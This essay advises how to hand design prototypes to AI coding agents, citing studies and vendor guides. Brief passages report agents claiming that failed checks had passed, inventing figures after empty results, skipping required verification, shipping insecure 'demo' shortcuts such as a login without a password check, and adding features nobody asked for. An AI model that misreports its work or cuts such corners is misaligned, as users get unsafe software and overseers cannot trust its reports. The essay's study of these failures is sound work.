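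They attributed 174 of these (14.7 percent) to "demo-oriented design", in which the agent chose a mechanism that was good enough for a demonstration. One app stored its users' access tokens in the browser after "encrypting" them with Base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse without a key. The code was commented "for demo". They attributed another 50 flaws (4.2 percent) to "forgotten obligations", meaning temporary code that nobody came back to. In one app, the login code looked up the user's email address and logged them in without checking a password. According to a comment, the check would be added later, when the database had a column for passwords.

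The 200 apps probably contain more leftovers than these numbers include. The audit counted only security flaws, so an app full of invented invoices could have passed. Deng and colleagues also relied partly on code comments to work out why a flaw was there, and agents don't always write them.

A simulated payment isn't always a mistake, though. *VISTA* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well coding agents turn designs into working applications. Its instructions require a clearly labeled demo mode with a mock purchase while the payment service's key is a placeholder, so an agent that builds one has done what it was told. A simulated payment would be a mistake on the invoice page, where both the customer and the firm would think it was real.

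The prototype's technical structure is the hardest leftover to see from outside. BuildBetter tells engineers to rebuild the page from their own components instead of copying its exported HTML into production. *Claude Design gives you a prototype. Then what?*, by the developer Alex, describes a habit tracker that began as a Claude Design prototype, which had sample habits and kept its data in the browser. The version Alex put online loses its data when the user reloads the page. Alex labels it a demo, so this may have been deliberate, but a visitor who missed the label could lose a month of records.

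The prototype also had features Alex hadn't asked for, including a way to reorder habits by dragging and a settings panel that the brief had ruled out. The review step Alex had set up between the prototype and the build caught them.

### Details that should have stayed

The habit tracker also has small examples of the reverse error. A flame emoji in the prototype became a droplet, and the date in the header turned slightly italic. Neither change matters much there, but an agent that makes such small changes without comment could just as easily change the invoice page's blue. The AI Studio user who complained about mock data also found that once the app finally worked, a side panel would disappear, an icon would change, or a button would go missing.

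Some binding details don't appear on the screen, so a screenshot of the working software can't record them. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (Waseem, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of several connected services built by prompting. When the AI tool regenerated one service, it changed the method of proving that a user had logged in, and other services that depended on that one began refusing requests. In another case, the tool renamed data fields, which broke the tests for the user interface.

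In *State-Aware Generation of Deployable Websites from Visual Prototypes and Requirements*, Pan, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured how often working features break during later edits by running the same functional checks on generated websites after each round of changes. With the strongest existing approach they tried, 3.0 percent of the checks that passed after one round failed after the next. The rate was 1.1 percent with their own method, which records which files implement which parts of the prototype. At 3 percent per round, a feature would have about a one in four chance of breaking over ten rounds. These checks cover behavior, so they would miss a changed color or a reworded label.

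### What the benchmarks can and can't count

Most early design-to-code benchmarks can't detect leftover sample content. According to *WebCraftBench* (2026), they compare the pixels, text or elements of the generated page with a reference design and never operate the application. A page that reproduced "Acme Corp" and all three invoices in dollars would do well, while one that fetched the customer's real invoices would lose points. The prompt in *Figma2Code* (2026) makes the design file "the authoritative source" for layout, colors and images. That is reasonable in a test of visual fidelity, but a good score is little evidence that an agent can tell sample content from requirements.

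Newer benchmarks test an application by operating it. For one of them, VISTA, people marked 8,487 controls in the designs for 18 applications and recorded what each should do. Guo and colleagues then tested 14 combinations of a model and a coding tool. On the web applications, 13 of the 14 were better at putting controls in the right place than at making them work. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored 0.756 out of 1 for placement and 0.505 for behavior.

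They also found at least one unresponsive control in 90.1 percent of the web applications they audited. This is less serious than it sounds, because one unresponsive control is enough to count an application, and the web designs have about 325 marked controls each on average. The automatic probes' results also differed from human judgments in 12 percent of a small sample. Pan and colleagues' measure is harder to dismiss because it covers only checks in which the first control was present and usable. Of these checks, 44.2 percent still failed with the strongest existing approach, against 33.3 percent with theirs.

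A gap between appearance and behavior could arise because agents tend to stop at what the prototype shows, or because behavior is harder to build. Neither benchmark separates these explanations. Smaller studies don't either, including *FlowCheck* (2026), which found 23 distinct failures in four apps built with three systems.

None of these studies counts how often a prototype's incidental features end up in the product, and there is little evidence about when a prototype is ready to become a product. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (Siddeeq, Waseem et al., 2026) reviews 266 sources on vibe coding, the practice of building software by prompting an AI model, often without reading the code. The sources run to September 2026 and include academic papers, industry reports and blog posts. None evaluates the move from prototype to production or a rule for deciding when to make it. The sources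 counted for that question mention safeguards 272 times, but only 38 of those mentions come with an empirical evaluation.

### Three causes of the same leftover

Suppose the finished invoice page shows three sample invoices from Acme Corp. The agent may have misread the sample as a requirement. It may have had no access to the billing service and used the sample data instead. Or it may have meant to connect the real data and stopped before doing so. The page looks the same in each case, but the remedies differ, so the cause is worth finding out.

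| Cause | What to look for in the record of the agent's work | What should remove the leftover |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading | No search for real invoices, or a plan that lists the three rows as something to build | A note that the rows are invented |
| Blocked access | A failed call, a missing key or an empty reply shortly before the sample data appears | A working connection |
| Unfinished work | A plan or comment about connecting real invoices, with no attempt to do it | More time or effort, or a request to finish |

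*Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) shows how to read such a record. For each of 263 failures, reviewers compared the request, the feedback, the agent's visible actions, the file changes and the final test results, then named the earliest mistake the evidence supported. Their categories distinguish an agent that never found the relevant code from one that wrote working logic but didn't connect it to the real interface. They also noted when an agent had tested a substitute for the path users take. A reviewer tracing leftover sample data can start with when it first entered the product's code.

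The agent's actions are better evidence than its closing message. In 8.3 percent of the runs that Guo and colleagues examined, a check failed and the agent claimed it had passed. In one run, the checking script stopped because a download tool was missing, and the agent still reported that the login and the pages worked.

The mistake is usually easiest to see where an agent couldn't get access to something it needed. In the journal app, the call failed because the key was a placeholder. Deng and colleagues describe an agent that got an error from an outside login service and worked around it by adding a second login method with a fixed username and password. They attribute 100 of the 1,186 flaws they report to quick fixes of this general kind.

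An agent can also fail to reach the data without an error. *SilentProbe* (2026) tested agents with services that return an empty result when a search uses a term they don't recognize. Of 192 runs, 94 ended on an empty result. The agents tried a different term in only 11 of those and never recovered the data. Most hedged their answers, but in 12 percent of cases the agent gave the user a made-up figure. Error messages alone would not reveal these failures, so a reviewer also needs to see what the service returned.

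The evidence for misreading is mostly anecdotal. In *GPT has a Pinocchio problem*, a thread on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, one user describes banning fake code in prompts, project rules and saved memories. The agent kept writing it until the user deleted the fake code already in the project. Another user traced a lot of mock code to the word "demo" in a rules file. Both stories fit the copying experiments, in which some models followed a nearby example over a stated rule. But neither user ran a comparison, and the causes are easy to confuse. In the AI Studio complaint, Gemini may have taken the example results as the data to display, or the app may have failed to reach the user's service.

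Unfinished work is difficult to prove, because a record seldom shows why an agent stopped. The missing password check is a likely case, since the comment shows that the agent knew what was left to do. Guo and colleagues also found that in 44.5 percent of runs the agent never opened the design screenshots, and in 73.0 percent it skipped the page-by-page check that its instructions required.

An agent's effort can also change when the user has changed nothing. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort level to medium after feedback that the model was using too many tokens. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about worse results to three product changes and says the company had resolved them by April 20. Someone comparing apps built before and after such a change could easily blame the prototype for a difference that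 came from the tool.

To test what causes these flaws, Deng and colleagues took 70 of them from their audit, restored each project to its state before the flaw, and asked an agent for the same feature again. They did this three times under each of eight conditions. The table shows how often the flaw came back in the 14 cases of demo-oriented design and the seven cases of forgotten obligations.

| Condition | Demo-oriented design | Forgotten obligations |
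|---|---|---|
| Short request, GPT-5.6 Terra | 31.0% | 28.6% |
| Same, plus "ready for production" | 11.9% | 14.3% |
| Same, plus a set of security instructions | 11.9% | 28.6% |
| Same, plus "write well-structured code" | 23.8% | 28.6% |
| Same, plus "review your changes" | 26.2% | 28.6% |
| Short request, stronger model (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 23.8% | 28.6% |
| Detailed request with technical instructions | 54.8% | 52.4% |

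Asking the agent to review its work barely helped, but telling it that the software was for production cut demo shortcuts from 31.0 percent of runs (13) to 11.9 percent (5). This suggests that the agent could often build the real thing but assumed a demo was enough. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the numbers are small and "ready for production" may also make an agent work harder. The detailed request produced the worst results. Deng and colleagues, who read the records of the runs, think it led the agent to follow the wording more literally and use less judgment.

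Lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain the flaws either. Across all eight conditions, they reappeared in 434 runs, and in 90 of those the agent had acknowledged the risk but delivered the insecure code anyway, often with a warning or comment instead of a fix.

A team could test the invoice page the same way by giving the agent a working connection to the billing service, changing nothing else, and running the task again. If the Acme invoices were still there, blocked access wasn't the whole explanation, and the team could next try adding a note that the rows are invented, and then a higher effort setting. Each test would need more than one run, because in Deng and colleagues' experiment, 22 percent of the combinations of flaw and condition gave mixed results across three identical runs.

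## How literally an agent should read its material

An agent can have every file it needs and still build the wrong page, because it also has to decide how closely to follow what the user gave it. The detailed requests that backfired in Deng and colleagues' experiment seem to have made the agent follow too closely. The AI Studio user whose icons kept changing complained of the opposite.

An agent that reads its instructions literally does only what they state, while one that reads for intent works out what the user is trying to achieve and uses that to fill in whatever the instructions leave open. Real agents fall somewhere in between.

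### The case for each reading

A user can predict from the request alone what a literal agent will build. If the result is missing something, the user can add a sentence to the request and expect only that to change in the next version. This predictability matters most to a company that runs one carefully tested prompt on thousands of documents, because a well-meant variation in a single answer could break the program that reads the output.

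Literal reading also keeps out additions nobody requested. Someone has to review and maintain each addition, and the user may already have decided against it, as Alex had with the habit tracker's settings panel. The agent often can't judge well which additions would be welcome. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), an assistant rarely knows the user's full situation or what will happen to its output. If the agent doesn't guess, someone who knows the business can decide.

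One argument for reading for intent is that people leave a lot out of their requests. The product manager asked for a page where customers could pay their invoices but didn't write that the money should reach the firm, because hardly anyone would think to. Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (2026) calls such gaps between the request and the real project "unknowns", and says a bigger job has more of them. At each one, Claude has to act on its best guess of what the user wants.

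An agent that reads its material literally still faces the same gaps in it. When a bank refuses a card, the page has to respond somehow, even if only by staying unchanged, so an agent that writes no error message has still decided what the customer sees. This seems to be the best argument against strict literalness in programming.

Stating the intent behind an instruction also helps an agent apply it to cases that its author didn't foresee. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide to the company's current models, contrasts a bare ban on ellipses with an explanation that a text-to-speech engine will read the answer aloud and can't pronounce them. Given that reason, a model can also avoid tables, which the ban doesn't cover but which would sound just as bad.

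### Both readings on the invoice page

Suppose the product manager's whole request is "Build the real invoice page from this prototype."

| Feature of the prototype | An agent that copies it literally | An agent that reads for intent | Which result the firm can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Acme Corp" | Keeps it | Puts in the firm's name | Intent |
| Dollar signs | Keeps them | Looks up each invoice's currency, or settles on dollars as the likeliest | Intent, if the agent looks it up |
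| A Pay button that always succeeds | Keeps it | Connects a payment service and handles refusals | Intent |
| The header's blue | Keeps it | May switch to the component library's default | Literal |
| No button for deleting invoices | Adds none | May add one, because similar pages have one | Literal |

A literal agent treats the prototype's placeholders as requirements. An agent that reads for intent gets much of its idea of what users want from what is usual, so it makes mistakes where this firm differs from most. Pages normally take their colors from the component library, so the agent sees no reason to make an exception for the header. For the dollar amounts, it might search the billing code and find five currencies, or it might reason that a typical firm bills in one currency and not check.

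An agent can also be literal about either the user's sentence or the prototype. The user's sentence is a request for a real page, so an agent that read it literally would connect real payments. The same agent could change the blue without disobeying anyone, because the sentence doesn't mention it. When a company describes a model as literal, it usually means that the model follows written instructions literally, which doesn't indicate how much of a mock-up the model will copy.

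### What the developers want from their models

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a document on how their models should behave. In its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) asks the model to consider the intent and context behind an instruction as well as its literal wording, but forbids it to act on goals that its instructions neither state nor logically require. When someone describes a conflict with a coworker, for instance, the model may suggest how to approach the coworker but may not message them itself.

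The model should use the intent behind its instructions to interpret them, but not to go beyond them. A page where customers can pay arguably has to handle refused cards, so a request for one covers an error message even if nobody mentioned it, but not a button for deleting invoices.

When the intent is unclear, OpenAI wants the model to give a robust answer or make a safe guess, state its assumptions, and ask questions where appropriate. In one sample conversation, a user asks the assistant to book a business trip to London. Before booking anything, the assistant lists its plan, including a $4,000 total budget the user never mentioned. The user can correct the budget much more easily at this stage than after the trip is booked.

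The agent doesn't need to know whether the firm bills in one currency or in five, because it can build a page that reads the currency from each invoice's record. It does have to choose a color for the header, and keeping the blue is the safe guess. The firm loses little if the color turns out not to matter, but a different color would make the page unusable if the firm requires blue.

OpenAI also ranks the sources of instructions by authority. Images, quoted text and tool outputs have no authority by default, and gain it only when a higher-ranking instruction, such as the user's message, delegates it to them. Under this rule, a mock-up has only the authority the user gives it, and "use this for the layout" delegates much less than "match this exactly". Applying the rule to sample data stretches it somewhat, because a dollar sign in the data isn't an instruction. OpenAI wrote the rule for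 instructions, such as a line on a compromised web page telling the assistant to turn off two-factor authentication.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* include an October 2025 qualification that a model may, in some cases, treat relevant tool output as having implicit authority if that fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects. A README that the agent opens during a handoff would probably qualify. OpenAI's summaries of the later revisions, in December 2025 and August 2026, mention no change to any of these passages.

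The Model Spec describes how OpenAI aims for its models to behave, usually zero to three months ahead of what they do, and OpenAI acknowledges that they don't fully follow it. The company also expects ambiguity to cause bigger problems as models grow more capable and act more independently. It is mainly concerned with values, because intelligence alone doesn't settle which trade-off to make, but an agent couldn't work out the five currencies through intelligence alone either.

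Anthropic takes a similar position in its January 2026 constitution for Claude. It asks Claude to interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally, and to attend to underlying goals and unstated standards. That leaves a lot of room between the two extremes, and the companies' models don't all fall in the same part of that range.

### What the companies report about particular models

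In its 2025 guide to the Claude 4 models, Anthropic warned that they "pay close attention to details and examples" as part of following instructions precisely. It told users to make sure their examples matched the behavior they wanted. The warning fits the three dollar invoices.

Anthropic added that customers who liked the "above and beyond" behavior of earlier models might now have to request it. Its sample request for an analytics dashboard includes "as many relevant features and interactions as possible". That wording would be risky for the invoice page, where it could easily lead the agent to add the delete button. A more useful prompt in the guide calls for a solution that works for all valid inputs, not just the test cases, and forbids hard-coded values. Anthropic wrote it for agents that concentrate too much on passing tests, but a user could replace "test cases" with "sample invoices".

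According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8*, the model takes instructions literally. It doesn't silently extend an instruction from one item to another or infer requests that the user didn't make, particularly at low effort. If a user had three invoices in dollars and asked it to show the first in the customer's own currency, it might leave the other two in dollars. To change all three, the user would have to write "every invoice". Anthropic reports that this makes the model more precise and reduces unnecessary work, and recommends the model for tasks in which the user wants predictable behavior.

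Reading instructions literally can cause problems in code review. Some teams had told earlier models to report only serious bugs. Given the same instruction, Opus 4.8 may search just as thoroughly and find the minor bugs, but leave them out of its report. A team that didn't realize this could conclude that the new model was worse at finding bugs. Something similar could happen to a team that has always written "match the mock-up exactly" and relied on the agent to make an exception for the fake login.

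A model that follows instructions literally still uses its own defaults for anything they leave unspecified. Without a specified style, Opus 4.8 tends to produce cream backgrounds, serif headings and terracotta accents, which Anthropic considers a poor fit for financial software. Telling it to avoid cream usually makes it switch to another fixed palette. Exact color values work reliably, so the safest way to request the firm's blue would be to include its color code.

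Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* describes a model that needs less direction. A brief instruction can steer it as well as a long list of cases, and detailed instructions written for older models can make its work worse. It also tends to do better when the prompt gives the reason for a request, so Anthropic suggests that users explain the larger task, whom it is for, and what the result will make possible. But Fable 5 occasionally does things nobody asked for, such as drafting an email or creating backup branches of the code, so Anthropic also recommends stating what the model should and shouldn't do.

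OpenAI gives similar advice for GPT-5.6, which came out in July 2026. *Using GPT-5.6* reports that the model is better at inferring users' goals and how much work they want, so users often don't have to prescribe every step. They should still supply background knowledge, hard constraints and criteria for success. On the invoice page, the five currencies would be background knowledge and the blue would be a hard constraint.

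OpenAI also recommends shorter prompts. In a sample of its internal coding-agent tests, leaner system prompts (the standing instructions an agent receives before the user's request) raised scores by roughly 10 to 15 percent and reduced the number of tokens by 41 to 66 percent. OpenAI treats these figures as directional, and they don't isolate the effect of examples because the advice combines removing repeated instructions and examples with simplifying tool descriptions. OpenAI recommends keeping any example that encodes a product requirement, which is sensible but requires the user to know which examples do.

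The guides listed in *Prompting best practices* show a less steady move from literal models to models that read for intent than these reports might suggest. Anthropic names literal instruction following among the features that set Claude Sonnet 5 apart from its predecessor. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, it lists initiative and scope, and for Claude Fable 5.2, approvals and "code ownership". For all of these models, it still generally advises users to ask explicitly for anything beyond what the task strictly requires. It also tells users to re-check any technique that comes from work with a different model on their own tests.

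All of this comes from the companies that sell the models, and none of it measures literalness. It is good evidence of what their engineers noticed and thought worth telling customers, but it can't show how often a given model would keep the dollars.

### When advice against over-engineering protects the happy path

Users who want fewer additions can copy the prompt that Anthropic's guide to Fable 5 provides for preventing unrequested tidying at higher effort settings. Under this prompt, the agent should not add features or abstractions beyond what the task requires, design for hypothetical future requirements, or include error handling, fallbacks or validation "for scenarios that cannot happen".

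For an ordinary bug fix, this is reasonable. With a prototype, the result depends on how the agent decides what the task requires and what can happen. If it relies on the prototype for both, it will assume payments can't fail, because the prototype's Pay button always works. It will see support for other currencies as a hypothetical future requirement, and a small function that formats amounts in the invoice's currency as a needless abstraction, because the prototype uses a plain dollar sign. The agent could follow every line of the prompt and still deliver a page that handles only successful payments in dollars.

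An exception in the prompt removes much of this danger. The agent should still validate at "system boundaries", which Anthropic explains as user input and external APIs (a program's connections to outside services). A customer's password is user input and the payment company is an outside service, so the agent should check the login and handle a refused card, whatever the prototype shows.

But the invoice page needs several things that have nothing to do with invalid data. When a new customer has no invoices, the billing service correctly returns an empty list, and the page needs a message for that. A list of 900 invoices is also valid, and so is an amount in yen. An outage of the billing service might fall outside the exception as well, because the service belongs to the firm and the prompt tells the agent to trust internal code.

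Validation also doesn't guarantee that the customer learns about a failure. As in the journal app, an agent could catch the failure, log it, and leave the customer looking at an unchanged page.

Still, the prompt is worth keeping because it would prevent some leftovers. Its restriction on fallbacks discourages code that shows sample invoices whenever the billing service fails. It also tells the agent to avoid half-finished implementations, such as a login that doesn't check the password. The user can keep these benefits by adding a sentence about what can happen: "Banks refuse cards, new customers have no invoices, and the billing service is sometimes down." The agent can then no longer treat those events as impossible, and the rest of the prompt still discourages it from inventing a settings panel.

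Under OpenAI's sample policy for GPT-5.6, an agent can make changes within the scope of a request without asking, but must get confirmation before materially expanding that scope. An agent that took the prototype as the full extent of the job might stop and ask whether to add an error screen. The question would be slightly annoying, but better than a missing screen that nobody noticed.

### Setting the degree of literalness

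No single degree of literalness suits the whole invoice page. The firm needs a literal reading of the colors, a reading for intent of the login and payments, and a firm limit on new features. A user can set these separately in a short request:

> This page will go live for all our customers, including those abroad, so they can pay without phoning us. Match the prototype's colors and layout exactly. Treat its text, data and behavior as illustrations, and take the real rules from our billing code. Handle refused payments, empty lists and outages. Don't add other features, but tell me about any you think are missing.

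The opening sentence gives the reason, which should help the agent with decisions the other sentences don't cover. "Customers abroad" is a hint about currencies, and "go live" should discourage demo shortcuts, as "ready for production" seemed to do in Deng and colleagues' experiment. The final sentence lets the user hear the agent's ideas before they are built. Treating all the text as illustrative is a little crude, since the firm may want some of the button labels, but a user who knows of such exceptions can mark them individually.

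The user can also set how readily the agent acts. Anthropic offers two opposite prompts. One instructs Claude to infer the most useful action when the intent is unclear, and to look up missing details with its tools instead of guessing. The other instructs it to respond to ambiguity with research and recommendations, and to change files only when the user explicitly asks. The instruction to look things up would suit the question about currencies, because the billing code contains the answer. The more cautious prompt makes sense while the product manager is still deciding what the page should do.

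The effort setting also affects literalness. According to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, effort influences how many files Claude reads, how much it verifies, and how far it goes before checking in with the user. At lower effort, it tends to ask the user for context instead of working something out. Higher effort should therefore make the agent more likely to find the five currencies by itself. It can also lead to more unrequested tidying on Fable 5, so the best choice for the invoice page is probably high effort with a written limit on features.

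Emphasis is a poor way to make an agent more literal. OpenAI reports that repeating an instruction such as "ask first" can make GPT-5.6 seek approval for safe, expected steps. Anthropic gives similar advice for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which can overreact to phrases like "CRITICAL: You MUST" in instructions about tools. Writing "match the prototype EXACTLY" three times might likewise make an agent keep the dollar signs along with the blue. This extrapolates from advice about approvals and tools, but a team could easily test it by running the same request with and without the emphasis and comparing the two pages.

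## Marking which parts of a prototype or example are binding

A request such as "match the colors exactly and treat the text as an illustration" marks whole groups of a prototype's features as binding or not binding. The instruction is wrong for any exception within a group, such as a line of small print that the firm's lawyers wrote. Someone who knows the business has to go through the prototype feature by feature to find the exceptions.

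### Sorting the invoice page

The person handing off the prototype starts by listing its features. One feature may need two lines. For example, the firm wants a login, but not one that accepts any password. The list should also include anything somebody may have left out on purpose, such as the delete button. One line can cover all the details that nobody has a view on, such as the margins.

To find out whether a feature is binding, it is better to ask whether the requester would object if it changed than whether they want it, because people will probably say yes to anything that already looks fine on the screen. It also helps to name a particular change. A product manager may well say yes if asked whether the dollar signs are right, but is more likely to check with the finance department if asked, "Would you mind if a customer in Berlin saw euros?"

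| Feature of the prototype | Would the firm object if it changed? | Sorted as |
|---|---|---|
| The header's blue | Yes | Binding |
| The gray of the borders | No | Illustrative |
| "Acme Corp" and the lorem ipsum | No, it would object if they stayed | Illustrative |
| Three invoices with invented amounts | No, it would object if they stayed | Illustrative |
| Dollar signs on every amount | No, because customers pay in five currencies | Illustrative |
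| A login before the invoices | Yes | Binding |
| Any password works | No, it would object if that stayed | Illustrative |
| A Pay button beside each unpaid invoice | Yes | Binding |
| Every payment succeeds | No, it would object if that stayed | Illustrative |
| No button for deleting invoices | Yes | Binding |
| Newest invoice at the top | Nobody has thought about it | Undecided |
| Dates in the form 03/04/2026 | Nobody has thought about it | Undecided |

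Even the date format can matter, because 03/04/2026 is March 4 to an American and April 3 to most Europeans, so a customer could pay a month late. A feature can also be partly binding. Of the features that the design tool had added to the habit tracker without being asked, Alex kept a statistics bar, dropped the settings panel, and limited reordering by dragging to desktop computers, the only place it worked.

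The next step is to write each binding feature as an acceptance criterion, a checkable statement that must be true before the work counts as done. Specifying that a header's background is #1A4F8B avoids arguments about whether it is "on-brand". Some criteria will cover things the prototype doesn't show. For example, marking the dollar signs as illustrative lets the agent change them but doesn't tell it what to use instead, so the note also needs a criterion about currencies.

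The firm should then list what the prototype fakes. The table already marks most of these features as illustrative, but that label only means the agent may change them, and the firm needs them changed. The list should also include fakes that aren't visible on the screen, such as storing the invoices in the browser.

The final step is to list the states that the prototype doesn't show. One way to find them is to ask, for each piece of data the page gets from elsewhere, what happens if it comes back empty, much larger than expected, late, or not at all. For the list of invoices, the cases are a new customer, a customer with 900 invoices, a slow connection and an outage. For a payment, they include a refused card and a bank that takes a day to respond. Asking Claude Design for these screens before the handoff, as Anthropic advises, shortens the list, although the new screens need sorting too.

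The resulting note to the agent might read:

> This page will go live so that our customers, including those abroad, can pay without phoning us. The prototype shows the layout and the order of the steps. Where it differs from this note, follow the note.
>
> Required:
> - The header's background is #1A4F8B.
> - Customers log in through our existing customer login and see only their own invoices.
> - Each amount appears in the currency on its invoice record. Our billing code lists all the currencies. An invoice for 5,000 yen shows ¥5,000.
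> - Every unpaid invoice has a Pay button. An invoice shows "Paid" only after the payment company confirms the payment.
> - Customers can't delete invoices.
>
> These parts of the prototype are fake, so replace them: "Acme Corp", the help text, all three invoices, the login, the payments, and the storage in the browser.
>
> The page must also handle cases the prototype doesn't show: a customer with no invoices, a customer with 900, a slow connection, a refused card, a payment that is still pending, and an outage of the billing service.
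>
> We haven't decided on the order of the invoices or the date format. Tell me what you choose.
>
> Everything else in the prototype is illustrative. Keep its layout and colors unless you have a reason to change them, and list your changes. Suggest extra features, but don't build them.

The last paragraph sets a default for unlisted details, which make up most of the page. Without it, the agent would have to guess whether an unlisted detail was unimportant or forgotten.

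### What technical standards do

Technical standards present a similar problem. They mix rules with examples, and companies that confuse the two may build products that don't work together. Standards therefore separate normative text, which contains the rules an implementation has to follow, from informative text, which helps the reader understand those rules. MDN's *Normative*, an entry in a glossary for web developers, notes that informative sections often present examples or recommended practices, which nobody is obliged to follow.

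The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) publishes many of the web's standards. In *QA Framework*, Dubost, Rosenthal and colleagues (2005) advise its editors to label every section as normative or informative, so that readers can find the rules and be sure they are binding. A product then conforms if it satisfies the normative parts. They also recommend a checklist that shows which features are mandatory and lets the implementer answer yes, no or not applicable.

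Labeling a prototype section by section wouldn't work, because the same header contains both the required blue and the invented company name. Instead, the note can state the binding requirements, with the prototype as an illustration of them.

Standards authors disagree about how often to repeat the "non-normative" label. A comment on OASIS's *MMI* draft complained that the text used "example" twice and "sample" 21 times without giving the status of either. A reviewer in *GENART* wanted the words "non-normative" removed from the examples in a different draft, arguing that an example is by definition not a full specification and that the label seemed to reduce its value. In 2014, on a W3C mailing list, Marcos Caceres objected to labeling individual notes because standards already declare all notes and examples non-normative in one place. Shane McCarron replied that he was not going to scroll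 up to the conformance section.

McCarron's position seems better for agents. Experienced readers of standards know that an example isn't a rule, but an agent that opens the prototype's data file may have read the note many steps earlier. If a comment such as "Invented. Real invoices come in several currencies" sits directly above the three invoices, the agent will see it whenever it reads them.

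Many standards also grade their requirements, using words that Bradner (1997) defined for internet standards in *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels*, usually called RFC 2119. MUST marks an absolute requirement. SHOULD allows exceptions for valid reasons, but the implementer has to understand and weigh the consequences first. MAY marks something optional. On the invoice page, the blue is a MUST, the border gray is a MAY, and most of the layout is a SHOULD, because the firm likes it but would give it up if 900 invoices didn't fit in it.

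In RFC 2119, Bradner advised authors to use words like MUST and SHOULD sparingly, and not to impose a particular method where products can work together without it. He also wanted them to explain the security consequences of ignoring a requirement, because most implementers wouldn't have heard the discussion that produced it. A coding agent usually hasn't seen the discussion behind its requirements either.

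In *Deontological Keyword Bias* (2025), small open models were much less likely to read a sentence as an obligation when a weaker verb such as "recommend" or "want" replaced "must" or "have to", even in contexts that clearly involved a duty. "We'd like the header to stay blue" is therefore a risky way to state a requirement, and a model could mistake a stray "must" in the sample text for one. Dubost and colleagues similarly advise human authors to avoid language that sounds normative in informative sections.

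But inserting the keywords alone made almost no difference in early experiments for *One Step at a Time* (2026), which tested agents on written procedures from 12 domains. The rewritten procedures that worked used RFC 2119's keywords and also named the exact tool for each step, gave thresholds for decisions, and covered edge cases. These rewrites raised DeepSeek V3.2's success rate from 61 to 83 percent. The gain was 17.8 percentage points when the count included only successes in which the agent had carried out the procedure.

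A plain sentence about where to find each invoice's currency and how to display yen would thus help much more than "The page MUST support currencies." *PromptMN* (2026) proposes a notation for prompts, with separate marks for required, desirable, optional and forbidden items. Headings in ordinary English can make the same distinctions, and the product manager can read them.

### What existing handoff notes cover

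The README that Claude Design exports requires the agent to match the prototype's look but not its code structure. In a copy from May 2026, Anthropic also asks the agent not to take screenshots unless the user requests them, since the source files already contain all the dimensions and colors.

An April copy from Claude Design belongs to a bundle without chat transcripts but is otherwise nearly identical. Neither has anything about sample data or missing states, so an agent that follows either one closely has good reason to keep "Acme Corp" and the dollar signs.

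The product manager could correct this in the chat, where Anthropic recommends recording design decisions and the reasons for them, such as choosing tabs over a sidebar because users need to see all the sections at once. If the product manager added "The three invoices are invented, and the header's blue is required" before exporting, the agent would find it in the transcript. Some bundles have no transcripts, so it is safer to paste the full note into the handoff prompt as well.

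Design OS, a tool by the developer Brian Casel for designing a product before a coding agent builds it, comes with more complete instructions. In Builder Methods' *Export*, Casel says the agent still has to replace the sample data with real data, handle errors and loading, design for users who have no records yet, and build the services behind the page. The exported prompts also have the agent ask about logins and the technology to use. Each section of the product comes with test instructions that cover failures and empty lists as well as successes.

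The way Design OS organizes its files may help even more than these instructions. Its components, the reusable pieces of the interface, never import data but receive it from outside, and the sample records sit in a separate file. An invented invoice can reach the finished page only if the agent connects that file, whereas in an ordinary prototype it stays until the agent removes it.

| | Claude Design's README | Builder Methods' Design OS | The note for the invoice page |
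|---|---|---|---|
| Look | Reproduce exactly | Use the exported components | One exact color, the rest adjustable |
| Code structure | Free | Keep the components, build the rest | Free, except for the login and storage |
| Sample data | Nothing | Replace it | Replace it, using the billing code |
| Missing states | Nothing | Add error, loading and empty states | Add six named states |

General instructions can't include a particular firm's exceptions. Casel describes the exported components as production-ready, and the sample code on the same page is for a list of invoices with actions for creating, editing and deleting them. Those actions might suit a firm's own billing staff but would be a serious mistake on a page for customers, and an agent could make that mistake while following every instruction.

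A file of design rules can supply some of the missing information. Google has released a draft format called DESIGN.md, from its design tool Stitch, that lets an agent look up what a color is for. With such a file, the agent could tell the firm's blue from a gray that the design tool happened to pick. It would still need another source to learn that the invoices are invented.

### Examples in a prompt

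In-context examples need the same care on a smaller scale. In its prompting guide, Anthropic recommends examples that resemble the real task, cover edge cases, and vary enough that Claude doesn't pick up unintended patterns. Variation matters because, by the size principle, any detail that all the examples share looks like a rule.

Uniform samples also hide problems in the design. HELIX's *Plan — sample-data concern (semantic faker, varied shapes)* (2026), a planning document for a development tool, points out that "a couple hardcoded rows" never test an interface with an empty list, a long list or a large number. Builder Methods recommends 5 to 10 realistic records for each part of a Design OS project, varied in length and status and including some edge cases. Steve Reaser, who built a product this way, reports that the messy records made it hard to design only for the happy path. This is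 one user's impression, but it makes sense, because a designer who sees a 70-character company name on the screen has to make room for it.

For the invoice page, a better set of samples might be:

| Sample | What it is there to show |
|---|---|
| $1,234.56, unpaid | An ordinary invoice |
| €4,000.00, overdue | The warning on a late invoice |
| €89.10, paid | A paid invoice has no Pay button |
| ¥5,000, unpaid | Yen have no decimals |
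| £12,000,000.00, unpaid, customer's name 70 characters long | Large amounts and long names fit |
| A customer with no invoices | The message on an empty page |

The two euro invoices deliberately have different statuses, because if the only euro invoice were overdue, an agent might connect the warning with the currency. The set also needs a sentence saying that the full list of currencies is in the billing code. Otherwise, an agent that sees samples in four currencies might assume the product supports only those four.

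Anthropic also recommends wrapping each example in tags so that Claude can distinguish it from the instructions. The tags don't show which parts of the example are binding, but the user can add this in a line or two: "This record shows the order of the fields. The currency and the amount are invented."

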